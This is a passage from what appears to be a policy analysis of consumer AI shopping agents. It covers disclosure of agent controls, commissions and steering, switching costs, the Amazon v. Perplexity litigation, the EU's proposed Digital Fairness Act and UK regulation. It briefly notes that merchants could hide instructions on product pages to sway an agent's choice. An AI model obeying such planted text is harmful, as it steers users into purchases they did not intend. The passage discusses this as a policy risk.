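Users can compare controls only if developers describe them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. The sample contains 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 products that automate work inside companies. The researchers used public documents and correspondence with developers to record 45 items of information about each agent, from its design to its safety features.

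Developers disclosed much more about what their agents could do than about how safe they were. They published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Thirteen agents worked with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them. An evaluation of the underlying AI model is a poor substitute because it does not cover the tools, permissions and prompts that turn the model into an agent.

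The gaps extended to controls that a user might need during a task. Twelve agents either gave users no way to monitor their usage or told them only when they had reached a limit. Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them. Some of these may have had an undocumented stop button, but a control that isn't documented cannot influence a buyer's choice between agents.

The Index predates Muse and covers more office software than shopping agents, so its percentages do not carry over directly to consumer products. Meta published long accounts of Muse's design and safety on launch day, which let outsiders see where the product fell short of them. Agents that handle money may also be better documented because people demand it. Even so, the figures suggest that by the end of 2025 competition had done little to make developers report how well their oversight worked.

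### Whether the controls will last

These products mostly do not have to pay for themselves yet. Revenue from Muse was almost purely theoretical in October, according to The Daily Upside, and a Deutsche Bank analyst predicted that it could be anywhere from $2.4 billion to $36 billion in 2030. Meta is spending heavily on computing to attract users, and Zuckerberg wants to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. At this stage, a developer gives up little by offering generous controls. The conflict of interest that Chan and colleagues described will start to matter when merchants are paying fees and investors expect those fees to grow.

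Meta's history gives some reason for doubt. In 2011 it settled FTC charges that it had told people they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it, according to Techlicious. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads all grew large with few or no advertisements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, and ChatGPT began showing ads less than two years later.

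Controls can also change for reasons unrelated to revenue. When Stripe introduced its wallet for agents in 2026, users reviewed and approved each spend request, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The option to approve a budget instead gives the agent more freedom, but it also spares the user many prompts. Anthropic's switch to automatic monitoring in Claude Code was similar. Knowing who benefits from each change, and whether users can still choose the older setting, would help distinguish such changes from those a developer makes to protect its commissions.

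Some controls would be harder to withdraw than others. If Meta releases the confidential version of Muse, Meta will no longer be able to read conversations in that version, so a later management could not quietly hand them to the advertising business. Encryption would not affect commissions, however, because Meta would still write the software that picks the headphones and the merchant would still pay Meta when they sold.

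## Whether users can switch to an agent with better controls

If Meta weakened Muse's approval prompts once merchant fees became important, users could punish it only by leaving. They would have to notice the change, find an agent with better controls, move their accounts and preferences to it, and still be able to shop where they did before. The argument that markets will supply enough control relies on the assumption that users can and will do all of this.

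The worked example gives a sense of how much protection users lose when leaving is costly. The user was best off with 75 reviews a year, and an agent that offers only q reviews leaves them 0.01(75 − q)² dollars a year worse off. Suppose a rival offers all 75, and moving to it costs the user K dollars a year. The user stays as long as

0.01(75 − q)² ≤ K,

so a developer that loses commission with each review can cut the number to

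q = 75 − 10√K.

| Yearly cost of switching | Fewest reviews that keep the user | Yearly loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75 | $1 |
| $1 | 65 | $4 |
| $9 | 45 | $16 |
| $36 | 15 | $49 |
| $56.25 or more | 0 | $72.25 |

A switching cost of one dollar lets the developer cut ten reviews, because the last few reviews before 75 are worth very little to the user. The formula also assumes that users know exactly what they are missing. Real users do not, so a developer could probably cut more.

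### What it costs to leave

An agent becomes useful only after the user has connected email, a calendar, shops and a payment card. Suppose that reconnecting these and setting permissions again takes two hours, which the user values at $18 an hour. For someone who expects to keep the new agent for four years, switching costs $9 a year, and the old developer can keep them by offering 45 reviews. For someone who expects to switch again within a year, the whole $36 falls in that year, and 15 reviews are enough. Rapid improvement in agents may therefore make people slower to switch for better controls, because they expect to replace the new agent soon too.

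Stored logins make switching agents less difficult if a separate company holds them. Link, Stripe's wallet, keeps the card apart from the agent, so users don't have to move it when they change agents. An agent's memory is harder to separate. A user can copy out a shoe size or a delivery address in a few minutes, but not what the agent has inferred from hundreds of orders, such as which brands they tend to return. European data protection law lets people move data they have provided from one company to another, but generally not the company's own inferences. The people who have used an agent longest therefore have the most to lose by leaving, even though they know its faults best.

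Many people never choose an agent. In May 2026 Amazon replaced its assistant Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which answers some of the queries that shoppers type into the search bar. Shoppers had to click an icon to use Rufus, but the new assistant appears by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Google has paid billions to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, even though users can change that setting, which suggests how valuable it is to be the default.

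Users who look for another agent may struggle to compare controls, because they cannot learn everything a setting does from its name. A proposed class action from 27 November 2026 alleges that Perplexity's Comet browser kept sending the company the full address of each page people visited after they switched off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* stresses that no court has ruled on the claim. Whatever the outcome, few users could check for themselves what a browser still sends after they change a setting.

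### Platform-supplied and user-chosen agents

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes, from a "bring-your-own" agent, which users take from shop to shop. LaMontagne explains in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that the platform's agent needs little setup and can use the platform's own features and data. But it may never show a competitor's product, even one that suits the shopper better. A bring-your-own agent can compare shops, and users can configure it to follow their preferences.

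That account of the bring-your-own agent describes an ideal. A user who brings Muse to a shop has chosen the agent, but Meta built it and plans to collect fees from merchants. The shopper avoids the shop's interest in selling its own goods but is exposed to Meta's interest in its retail partners. A bring-your-own agent funded only by subscriptions would come closer to the ideal.

Platform agents can also offer better versions of some controls. Amazon runs the checkout and the warehouse, so it can let a shopper cancel an automatic order within 24 hours, while an outside agent must use whatever cancellation process the seller offers. Shoppers might therefore get the best cancellation option from a shop's own agent and the least biased choice of seller from an outside agent. If both kinds can operate, each limits how badly the other can treat its users. Shahidi told LaMontagne that the technology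 could support either kind, and that companies and regulators are now making decisions that will be "hard to reverse once defaults are set".

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of whether shoppers can bring their own agents is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity over Comet. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents on its site around late 2024, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) summarises Amazon's allegations that the agent logged into customers' accounts, made requests that looked like ordinary browsing, and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, and that Perplexity ignored several demands to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real objection was that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The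 Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The federal law lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order) against Perplexity. She thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission whether or not the customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect.

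On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the judges understood the system. Comet runs on the user's computer, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The browser then requests the pages from Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

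The judges limited their decision. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying that they were not establishing a legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as in tort. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, points out that this could expose users to legal claims. A shop would probably not sue its customers, but it could close their accounts, and a customer with years of orders and subscriptions would take that threat seriously.

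The decision also gives nobody a right to access a site. It makes the anti-hacking laws harder to use against agents like Comet, but Amazon can still block them with software. Its reasoning may not protect Muse either, because Muse runs in Meta's data centre instead of on the user's own machine. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects this distinction to encourage developers to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. Users could watch such an agent more easily, but it could not work while their computer was off.

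Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. That left in place Judge Milan Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a judge narrowed that complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The August decision depended on how Comet connects to Amazon, so a version that connected differently could lead to a different result.

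### Amazon's exclusion of Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would use the store, that the agent does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at launch that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage and cannot see them.

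The effect on users depends on how much of their shopping they do at Amazon. Suppose a shopper places 40 of 100 yearly orders at a shop that admits one agent and blocks another, and that an agent saves $1 of effort per order after allowing for its mistakes. Switching to the blocked agent would then cost the shopper $40 a year. By the formula above, the admitted agent could cut its reviews to about 12 before the shopper left, however good the blocked agent's controls were.

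Using two agents avoids some of this problem. According to PYMNTS, many other companies accept Muse, including PayPal, Shopify and Ticketmaster. A shopper can therefore use Alexa at Amazon and Muse elsewhere. But a yearly budget set in one agent would not count spending through the other, and neither agent would compare Amazon's prices with other stores' and then buy the item where it is cheapest.

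Amazon and Meta have held talks about ending the block. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, cites unnamed sources who say search results and advertising are two of the main issues. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". If that meant showing Amazon's sponsored products inside Muse, users could shop on Amazon through Muse but would no longer have an agent without advertisements. Access deals could therefore weaken the controls that are already rarest. Amazon has more to offer Meta than a small developer has to offer Amazon, so new entrants with no partnerships might get worse terms or none.

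### The platforms' reasons for blocking agents

Amazon compares agents with food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and accept a restaurant's refusal to take part. The comparison is fair for a company that acts as a middleman, but weaker for a customer who already has an account and could place the same order by hand. Amazon also acts as a middleman itself, since its Buy for Me feature buys products from other brands' websites, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

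Security is a better reason. Engadget reports that JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described as "not secure" agents that move money by using shared passwords and copying what is on the screen. Agents also make fraud harder to detect, because banks and shops look for automated behaviour as a sign of theft, and an honest customer's agent behaves automatically. Walmart's checks for human visitors have interrupted Muse even though Walmart is one of its partners, and Zillow's defences against data copying sometimes catch agents that Zillow permits. Agents can also open far more pages than a person would, which adds to the load on a site's computers.

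An agent could ease most of these problems by identifying itself, using a limited credential instead of a password, and capping its requests. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so developers have little reason to build agents that do so unless access is assured. The security argument is therefore much stronger for setting conditions on access than for banning every agent except the platform's own.

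The other motive is advertising, which brings Amazon $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue, according to Herrera. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* cites a forecast of nearly $84 billion for 2026. Merchants pay much of this to appear higher in search results, and a higher position is worth less if nobody looks at the results. As with commissions, most of what Amazon lost would be a transfer rather than a loss to society, although Amazon might recover some of it by raising fees. A news site that earns money only from advertising has a stronger case for blocking agents, because an agent's visit earns it nothing, whereas Amazon still makes the sale. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, has set its default along these lines. Since 15 September 2026, new sites have blocked agents on pages that show advertisements unless the owner decides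 otherwise.

### The hold-up argument and certified access

A platform's power to block agents can lead developers to build fewer controls, even before the platform blocks any agents. *Delegation Rights* calls this a hold-up problem. To make an agent work well at a particular shop, a developer has to invest in things like reliable ordering and checks on what the user authorised, and most of that work has no value elsewhere. Once the developer has made the investment, the shop can demand a share of the benefit in return for access.

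Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work costs $30 per user and creates $50 of value that the developer could charge for. If the shop can threaten to block the finished agent, it might demand half of the $50, leaving the developer with $25, which does not cover its costs. A developer that foresees this will not do the work, and society loses $20 of net value. Users also have less reason to write detailed spending rules for an agent that may stop working next month.

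*Delegation Rights* proposes a limited right for users to have an agent act as their representative in their own accounts. The agent could do only what the user may already do, and the user could revoke its permission. The right would not cover copying a site's data in bulk or defeating its security checks. Because an unconditional right would still leave developers investing too little in safety, the paper would guarantee access only to certified agents. To be certified, an agent would have to prove that the user authorised it, keep records that others can audit, limit its requests and the data it collects, and reduce risks to others.

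In the paper's simulations, certification produces smaller losses than either an unlimited right for platforms to block agents or an unlimited right for users to bring them. The simulations use illustrative numbers and do not estimate what would happen at Amazon. Of the two unlimited rights, platform control does better where agents would expose other people's information, as on a social network, and user control does better where the value comes mostly from the agent's skill and the user's effort.

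Certification would make it easier to switch, since an agent with better controls could reach the same shops as its rivals. But the requirements concern safe access, so the developer of a certified agent could still rank products by commission and steer users to the $149 headphones. An audit trail would help expose this only if it recorded the options the agent rejected and what each seller paid. Established companies might also press for a standard their competitors could not afford to meet.

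### Access bills in the US Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has worked on two bills that would address access. The older one, the ACCESS Act, began as a measure to increase competition between social networks. In 2025 Warner reintroduced it with provisions that would let users appoint agents to act for them on social platforms. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) cites a Senate aide's example of a person who tells an outside agent to buy something on Facebook Marketplace. The act would therefore help users of a rival to Muse who wanted to shop on Meta's site. Amazon's store is not a social platform, so the act might not help Muse's users there.

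Warner's second bill concerns AI agents in general. At the end of June 2026 it was still a draft, which The Information had seen. PYMNTS reports that it covers how users can keep personal information confidential and whether companies such as Meta and Google may "throttle" other companies' agents. A ban on throttling would matter as much as a right of access, because an agent that a site admits but slows down will still lose users to the site's own agent.

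Neither bill was law when PYMNTS described them, and any bill Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Warner would then have to reintroduce his. Until a law or a court settles this, shops decide which agents can enter, and several sell a competing agent or the ads that an outside agent would skip.

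## Laws that would require controls

The access bills in the US Congress are mainly about which agents a platform has to admit. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, deals with the controls themselves. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on manipulative design, subscriptions and online games. Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers.

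This is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), and the text may change considerably. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, so they cannot bind anyone before the end of 2027.

### What Article 26 would require

The article applies to any company that offers consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can make decisions with legal effect for its user without human intervention. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says this includes both a retailer's own shopping assistant and an independent agent such as Muse. The definition does not require AI, so it may also cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital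 Fairness Act*, a Czech trade report, adds that the article covers an agent even if its user approves every purchase.

When someone first uses the agent, the developer must ask them to choose one of three settings:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only some contracts, by criteria the user sets, such as a maximum price;
- confirm nothing, so that the agent buys on its own.

The user can change the setting at any time, and the developer must send a lasting record of the choice. Whenever the agent asks, it must first show the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity.

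Under a separate rule, a developer that receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, must disclose this and get the user's confirmation for that contract, even if the user chose to confirm nothing. Suppose a shopper lets an agent buy anything under $150 without asking. An agent funded by subscriptions could order $149 headphones on its own, but one whose developer was paid to suggest them would first have to disclose the payment and get the shopper's confirmation.

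The first-use choice addresses a weakness in the market. In the worked example, a default of 15 reviews cost an average of $39.40 a year because most users never changed it, and a developer that must ask users to choose cannot rely on that inertia. The timing is less helpful, because people would choose before they had seen the agent make a mistake. New users tend to be wary, so many would probably begin by confirming everything. Those who grew tired of it could switch to no confirmation as easily as to a sensible limit.

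Breaking the rule would automatically count as an unfair practice. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. Competitors could also bring claims, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Shoppers rarely notice paid suggestions, but a rival that takes no commissions has the expertise to detect them and a reason to look. Courts could order a company to disclose how its online practices work, subject to trade secret protection, but could not order it to produce records that nobody kept.

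### A hundred prompts or none

In the worked example, an agent makes 100 purchases a year. If a merchant pays a commission on each and Article 26 treats every commission as a conflict, the agent has to ask the user 100 times, whatever the user wants. An agent funded by subscriptions asks as often as its user chooses, which may be never.

| Arrangement | Prompts a year | Combined yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
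| Commission, no rule, developer captures half the user's gain | 15 | $23.25 |
| Commission, no rule, developer captures the whole gain | 45 | $56.25 |
| Commission, conflict rule, user reads every prompt carefully | 100 | $70 |
| Commission, conflict rule, user catches half the losses | 100 | $10 |
| Subscription, user confirms the 75 riskiest purchases | 75 | $71.25 |
| Subscription, user confirms nothing | 0 | $0 |

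The rule does a lot of good if people read the prompts, but it does harm if they don't. If a developer would have offered 45 prompts without the rule, the rule helps only if the user stays at least 89% as careful as a fresh reader (a ≥ 0.89), since 120a − 50 has to exceed $56.25. Testers in Anthropic's study approved many dangerous commands, so few people are likely to stay that careful over a year of buying groceries and phone chargers.

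Prompting users about purchases that carry commissions is also worth less than prompting them about the riskiest purchases. Suppose merchants pay commissions on 40 of the 100 purchases, and these 40 are no riskier on average than the rest. Careful reviews of them would save the user $40 and other people $8, and take $20 worth of attention, for a net gain of $28, compared with $52 for reviews of the 40 riskiest purchases.

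These figures leave out the steering that the rule is meant to stop. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a label and a warning removed only about a seventh of the model's influence on readers' choices, which gives some idea of how much disclosure might achieve. If a disclosure prompt also stopped a seventh of steered purchases, and steering cost the user $29 each time, as in the headphones example, the prompt would save the user about $4 per steered order. If each prompt took up 50 cents' worth of attention, the user would come out ahead if at least one commissioned order in eight were steered. That estimate is shaky, since the fall in the experiment was not statistically significant and a forced stop may work better than a label. Much of the $29 is also a transfer, so the gain to society would be smaller than the gain to the user.

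The stronger argument for the rule is that it gives developers a reason to earn money in ways other than commissions. Users can't see the conflict of interest that a commission creates, but they would notice the annoyance of extra prompts. At a 4% commission, an order under $12.50 earns the developer less than the 50 cents' worth of the user's time that a prompt would take. A developer that valued its users' time as they do would waive the commission on those orders so that the agent could place them without asking. On a $150 order it would earn $6 and keep asking. The rule would therefore probably end commissions on small repeat purchases but not on headphones and hotels, where a prompt is more useful anyway. A basket from one shop is normally a single contract, so a weekly grocery order would need one prompt, not thirty.

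As the last row of the table shows, users who pay for an agent without conflicts of interest may switch off every check, including those that spare banks and other people trouble. Article 26 gives the user the final say over the number of reviews, so at best it would deliver 75, the number that is best for the user, and the shortfall from harm to others would remain.

### Commissions, shops' own assistants and other open points

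The effect of the conflict rule depends on the words "for proposing a contract". CIOtrends reports that the law firm Bristows considers it unclear whether they cover a commission that the merchant pays only after a sale. OpenAI charged a 4% fee of this kind on Instant Checkout, and Meta plans to charge merchants for purchases made through Muse. If the rule excludes such fees, it would cover sponsored suggestions, which the leading agents mostly label or avoid already, but not the payments that users cannot see. The wider phrase "conflict of interest" might still cover those payments, because a developer that earns $5.96 more for recommending one pair of headphones over another has a conflict in the ordinary sense of the term.

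Retailers' own assistants raise the reverse problem. A shop always gains when its assistant sells its goods, so under a strict reading no shop's agent could buy from its own catalogue without asking the shopper. Amazon's automatic purchases, which go through when a product falls to the price the shopper set, might then be impossible in Europe. Amazon could reply that the shopper picked the product and the agent proposed nothing. That argument seems sensible when the shopper chose the item and the price, but it is much less convincing when the assistant decides which coffee maker to buy.

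Article 26 does not cover financial services, although the payday-loan tests by Maier and colleagues suggest that steering can do the most damage there. Other European laws regulate loans and investments. If an agent books a holiday and then suggests a loan to pay for it, this act would require a prompt for the holiday contract, while different rules would apply to the loan.

The proposal leaves the validity of contracts to the national laws of 27 countries, so those laws would determine who pays when an agent misreads an instruction. It also gives agents no right to access shops. Merchants could not force customers to use an agent, but they could keep blocking customers' own agents. A developer might therefore comply fully with Article 26 and still find that few shops accept its agent.

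William Fry identifies a further gap in the ban on manipulative design. The ban protects consumers, and may not cover a merchant that hides instructions on a product page to influence the agent. A confirmation prompt would help only if it gave the user some sign that hidden instructions had influenced the agent's choice.

### Who carries the burden, and industry's objections

The most heated criticism of the act so far concerns a different article, which would require apps to let people turn off addictive features such as video autoplay. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian social democrat in the European Parliament, said in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) that an "off" switch in the settings puts "all the responsibility on the user", while the apps' design works against the user's choice. Her group wants such features off by default.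 Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that many consumers want these features and that adults should have "choice and transparency".

Van Brempt's criticism applies only partly to Article 26. An agent would have to show its three settings to every new user, so nobody would need to find a hidden switch, and the conflict rule would apply whatever the user chose. But that rule only requires a developer to ask the user about a paid suggestion, not to look for a better unpaid one, and a shopper who taps "confirm" has accepted the result. A duty of loyalty would put that work on the developer. A law could combine the two, with the duty covering how the agent ranks options and the prompt covering any conflict that remains.

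Industry's main objection is that existing EU rules already address these harms. Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued this when the Commission consulted the public before drafting the act, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The argument has some force for ordinary websites, since the Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through their design, but it is weaker for agents. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for a Brussels think tank, explains that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchase. For example, the buyer must acknowledge an obligation to pay, and it is unsettled whether an agent can do that for them.

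Busch also wants rules that vary with how independently an agent acts and who runs it. Article 26 follows this advice in part, because most of its requirements are already met when the user confirms every contract, but it treats a start-up's independent agent and Amazon's assistant alike. Companies have better grounds to complain about timing. A year is short for redesigning purchase screens across Europe, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, particularly if the meaning of "for proposing" is still in dispute when the year begins.

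### Britain's use of existing law

UK regulators have so far chosen to apply existing laws. On 30 October 2026 the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. They welcomed personal agents but warned of fraud, unexpected data sharing and misleading recommendations. They said businesses should consider how users give an agent permission, who is responsible when it goes wrong, and how to disclose commercial interests that influence its recommendations. Lewis Silkin quotes the regulators as writing that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

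In a letter to ministers that DRCF (2026) published on 16 November, the regulators said they expect developers to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check each later change to the product against those requirements. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that an update that opens a new source of data or reduces human oversight can alter how the law applies, even if the product's purpose stays the same. Stripe's move from approving each purchase to approving a budget would be this sort of change.

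Muse's British launch on 24 November was the first real test. That day the competition regulator announced that Meta had amended its consumer terms after talks, and said it would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also warned that a company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent in effect provides payment services, credit broking or financial advice, and that regulated firms remain responsible for the AI systems they buy from others. The Paypers reports that the FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

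These warnings had some effect before anyone was fined. Cyprus Mail reports that the British version of Muse, unlike the American one, cannot see bank balances, investments or mortgage details, and that Meta wants to add banking only after it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, wrote in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that the ICO would act against firms that rush to market "without building meaningful user controls". The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

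Existing law can be enforced sooner than new rules. Britain obtained changes to Muse within weeks of its American release, at least a year before Article 26 could apply. Under existing law, Britain's competition regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, compared with the 6% the Commission has proposed, according to techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*. General duties can also continue to apply as a product changes, whereas a rule written around confirmation prompts may become outdated if monitors replace the prompts.

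Under the British approach, nobody can say in advance what a "meaningful" control is. Meta can send lawyers to talk to four regulators, but a 14-person start-up may have to guess. The approach also depends on regulators noticing a problem, and steering is hard to notice. A company could meet a duty to disclose commercial interests in general terms with a paragraph in its terms of service, which the European rule would not allow. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in October that the regulator was not yet seeking new powers over AI, though he thought Parliament might eventually need to reconsider which kinds of AI advice are regulated.

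The ICO and the competition regulator also advise users to start with an agent's most limited mode, check whether a permission covers one task or lasts indefinitely, and review the settings from time to time, according to Infobae's *El regulador de datos del Reino Unido advirtió a las empresas* (2026). The advice is sensible, but most people will not follow it, for the same reasons that they leave default settings unchanged.

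### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, resist the tendency to over-trust them, override their output and stop them. But the duty applies to high-risk uses, as Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act* notes. The act's list of these includes recruitment, exam marking, policing, border control and decisions about credit, but not everyday purchases such as headphones.

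The duty therefore doesn't cover most shopping agents, though it might cover one that assessed whether its user could repay a loan. Article 14 is also meant mostly to protect people about whom a system makes decisions, such as job applicants, by having a trained person at the company oversee it. A shopper who supervises an agent is an untrained customer, and the act's obligations on those who use AI systems exclude personal, non-professional use. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, concludes more broadly that the EU's digital rules capture AI agents "only in part".

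### Cookie banners

The EU has required controls before, and opponents of Article 26 often cite its rules on cookies. Since 2011, websites in the EU have needed a visitor's consent to store most tracking cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a browser. Cookie banners became more common after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tightened the definition of consent in 2018.

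Many cookie consent banners did not offer a fair choice. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used the five leading suppliers of consent banners. Only 11.8% met a minimal reading of the law's requirements, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance. In the paper's experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) found that 27 websites recorded consent even after the visitor had refused it.

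The rule did change some behaviour. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) used data from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites, and found that the company could observe about 12.5% fewer people after the GDPR took effect. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) estimated from a field experiment on a German shopping site that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively accept third-party cookies if banners followed privacy by default, which gave sites that depended on advertising a strong incentive to avoid such banners.

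French regulators fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million at the start of 2022 because refusing cookies took several clicks while accepting them took one. Google then added a "reject all" button across Europe, more than a decade after the consent requirement began. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to require one-click refusal, bar sites from asking again for six months after a refusal, and let people set their preferences once in the browser.

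The record supports CCIA's complaint about the banners, but partly because the law specified too little about design and left it to companies that lost money on every refusal. Article 26 is more precise about the choices a developer has to offer. The first-use question would also appear once per agent rather than on every website. The conflict prompt is more like a cookie banner because it would reappear with every commissioned order, and the developer writing it would earn more if the user said yes. A developer could easily write "we may receive a payment," and users could easily ignore it. A prompt showing the price of the best alternative that pays the developer no commission would be harder to ignore, but developers would have little reason to build it unless the law required it.

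### Payment authentication

A second mandate worked much better. The EU's second payment services directive requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code on the customer's phone. For an online purchase, the proof must be tied to the exact amount and payee. The rule applied from September 2019, but regulators gave online shops until the end of 2020 to comply, and British shops until March 2022.

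Fraud on cards from the European payments area fell from €1.87 billion in 2019, or 3.6 cents per €100 spent, to €1.53 billion in 2021, or 2.8 cents, according to the European Central Bank. Shopping moved online during the pandemic, and fraud is usually higher online, so the fall is fairly good evidence that the authentication rule worked. The bank and the European Banking Authority reported in 2024 that card fraud was about ten times as common when the payee was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Sellers there also differ in other ways, so authentication explains only some of that gap.

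Criminals adapted, though. According to the trade body UK Finance, fraud on British cards used remotely fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose to £399.6 million in 2024, partly because thieves tricked people into giving away their passcodes. Users could similarly be tricked into approving an agent's confirmation prompt if hidden text on a web page can make the agent describe a bad purchase as a good one.

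The extra step also lost merchants sales. Before the rule took effect, a study by 451 Research for Stripe forecast that it would cost European businesses €57 billion in the first year. The Commission's 2023 review of the directive estimated that failed transactions had cost merchants about €33.5 billion as a one-off, while lower fraud saved around €0.9 billion a year. Society lost less than merchants did, because a customer whose payment fails often buys from another merchant, or from the same one a few minutes later. If society lost 10 cents for each euro of failed sales, the cost would be €3.35 billion, which the fraud savings would cover in just under four years.

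This rule will apply to agents whether or not Article 26 passes. CIOtrends reports that it is unclear how Article 26 relates to payment authorisation, so a user who chose to confirm nothing might still get a prompt from the bank.

The payment rule owes part of its success to its exemptions. A payment company may skip the second proof of identity on remote card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is below 13 cents per €100, up to €250 if the rate is below 6 cents, and up to €500 if it is below 1 cent. Companies that prevent fraud by other means can therefore interrupt their customers less often. Article 26 has no similar exemption for conflicts of interest, so a commission-funded agent that has never steered anyone would have to ask users as often as one that steers them daily. Such an exemption would require a way to measure steering. Banks can count fraud because customers report it,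 but a shopper who overpaid $29 for working headphones has no fraud or defect to report.
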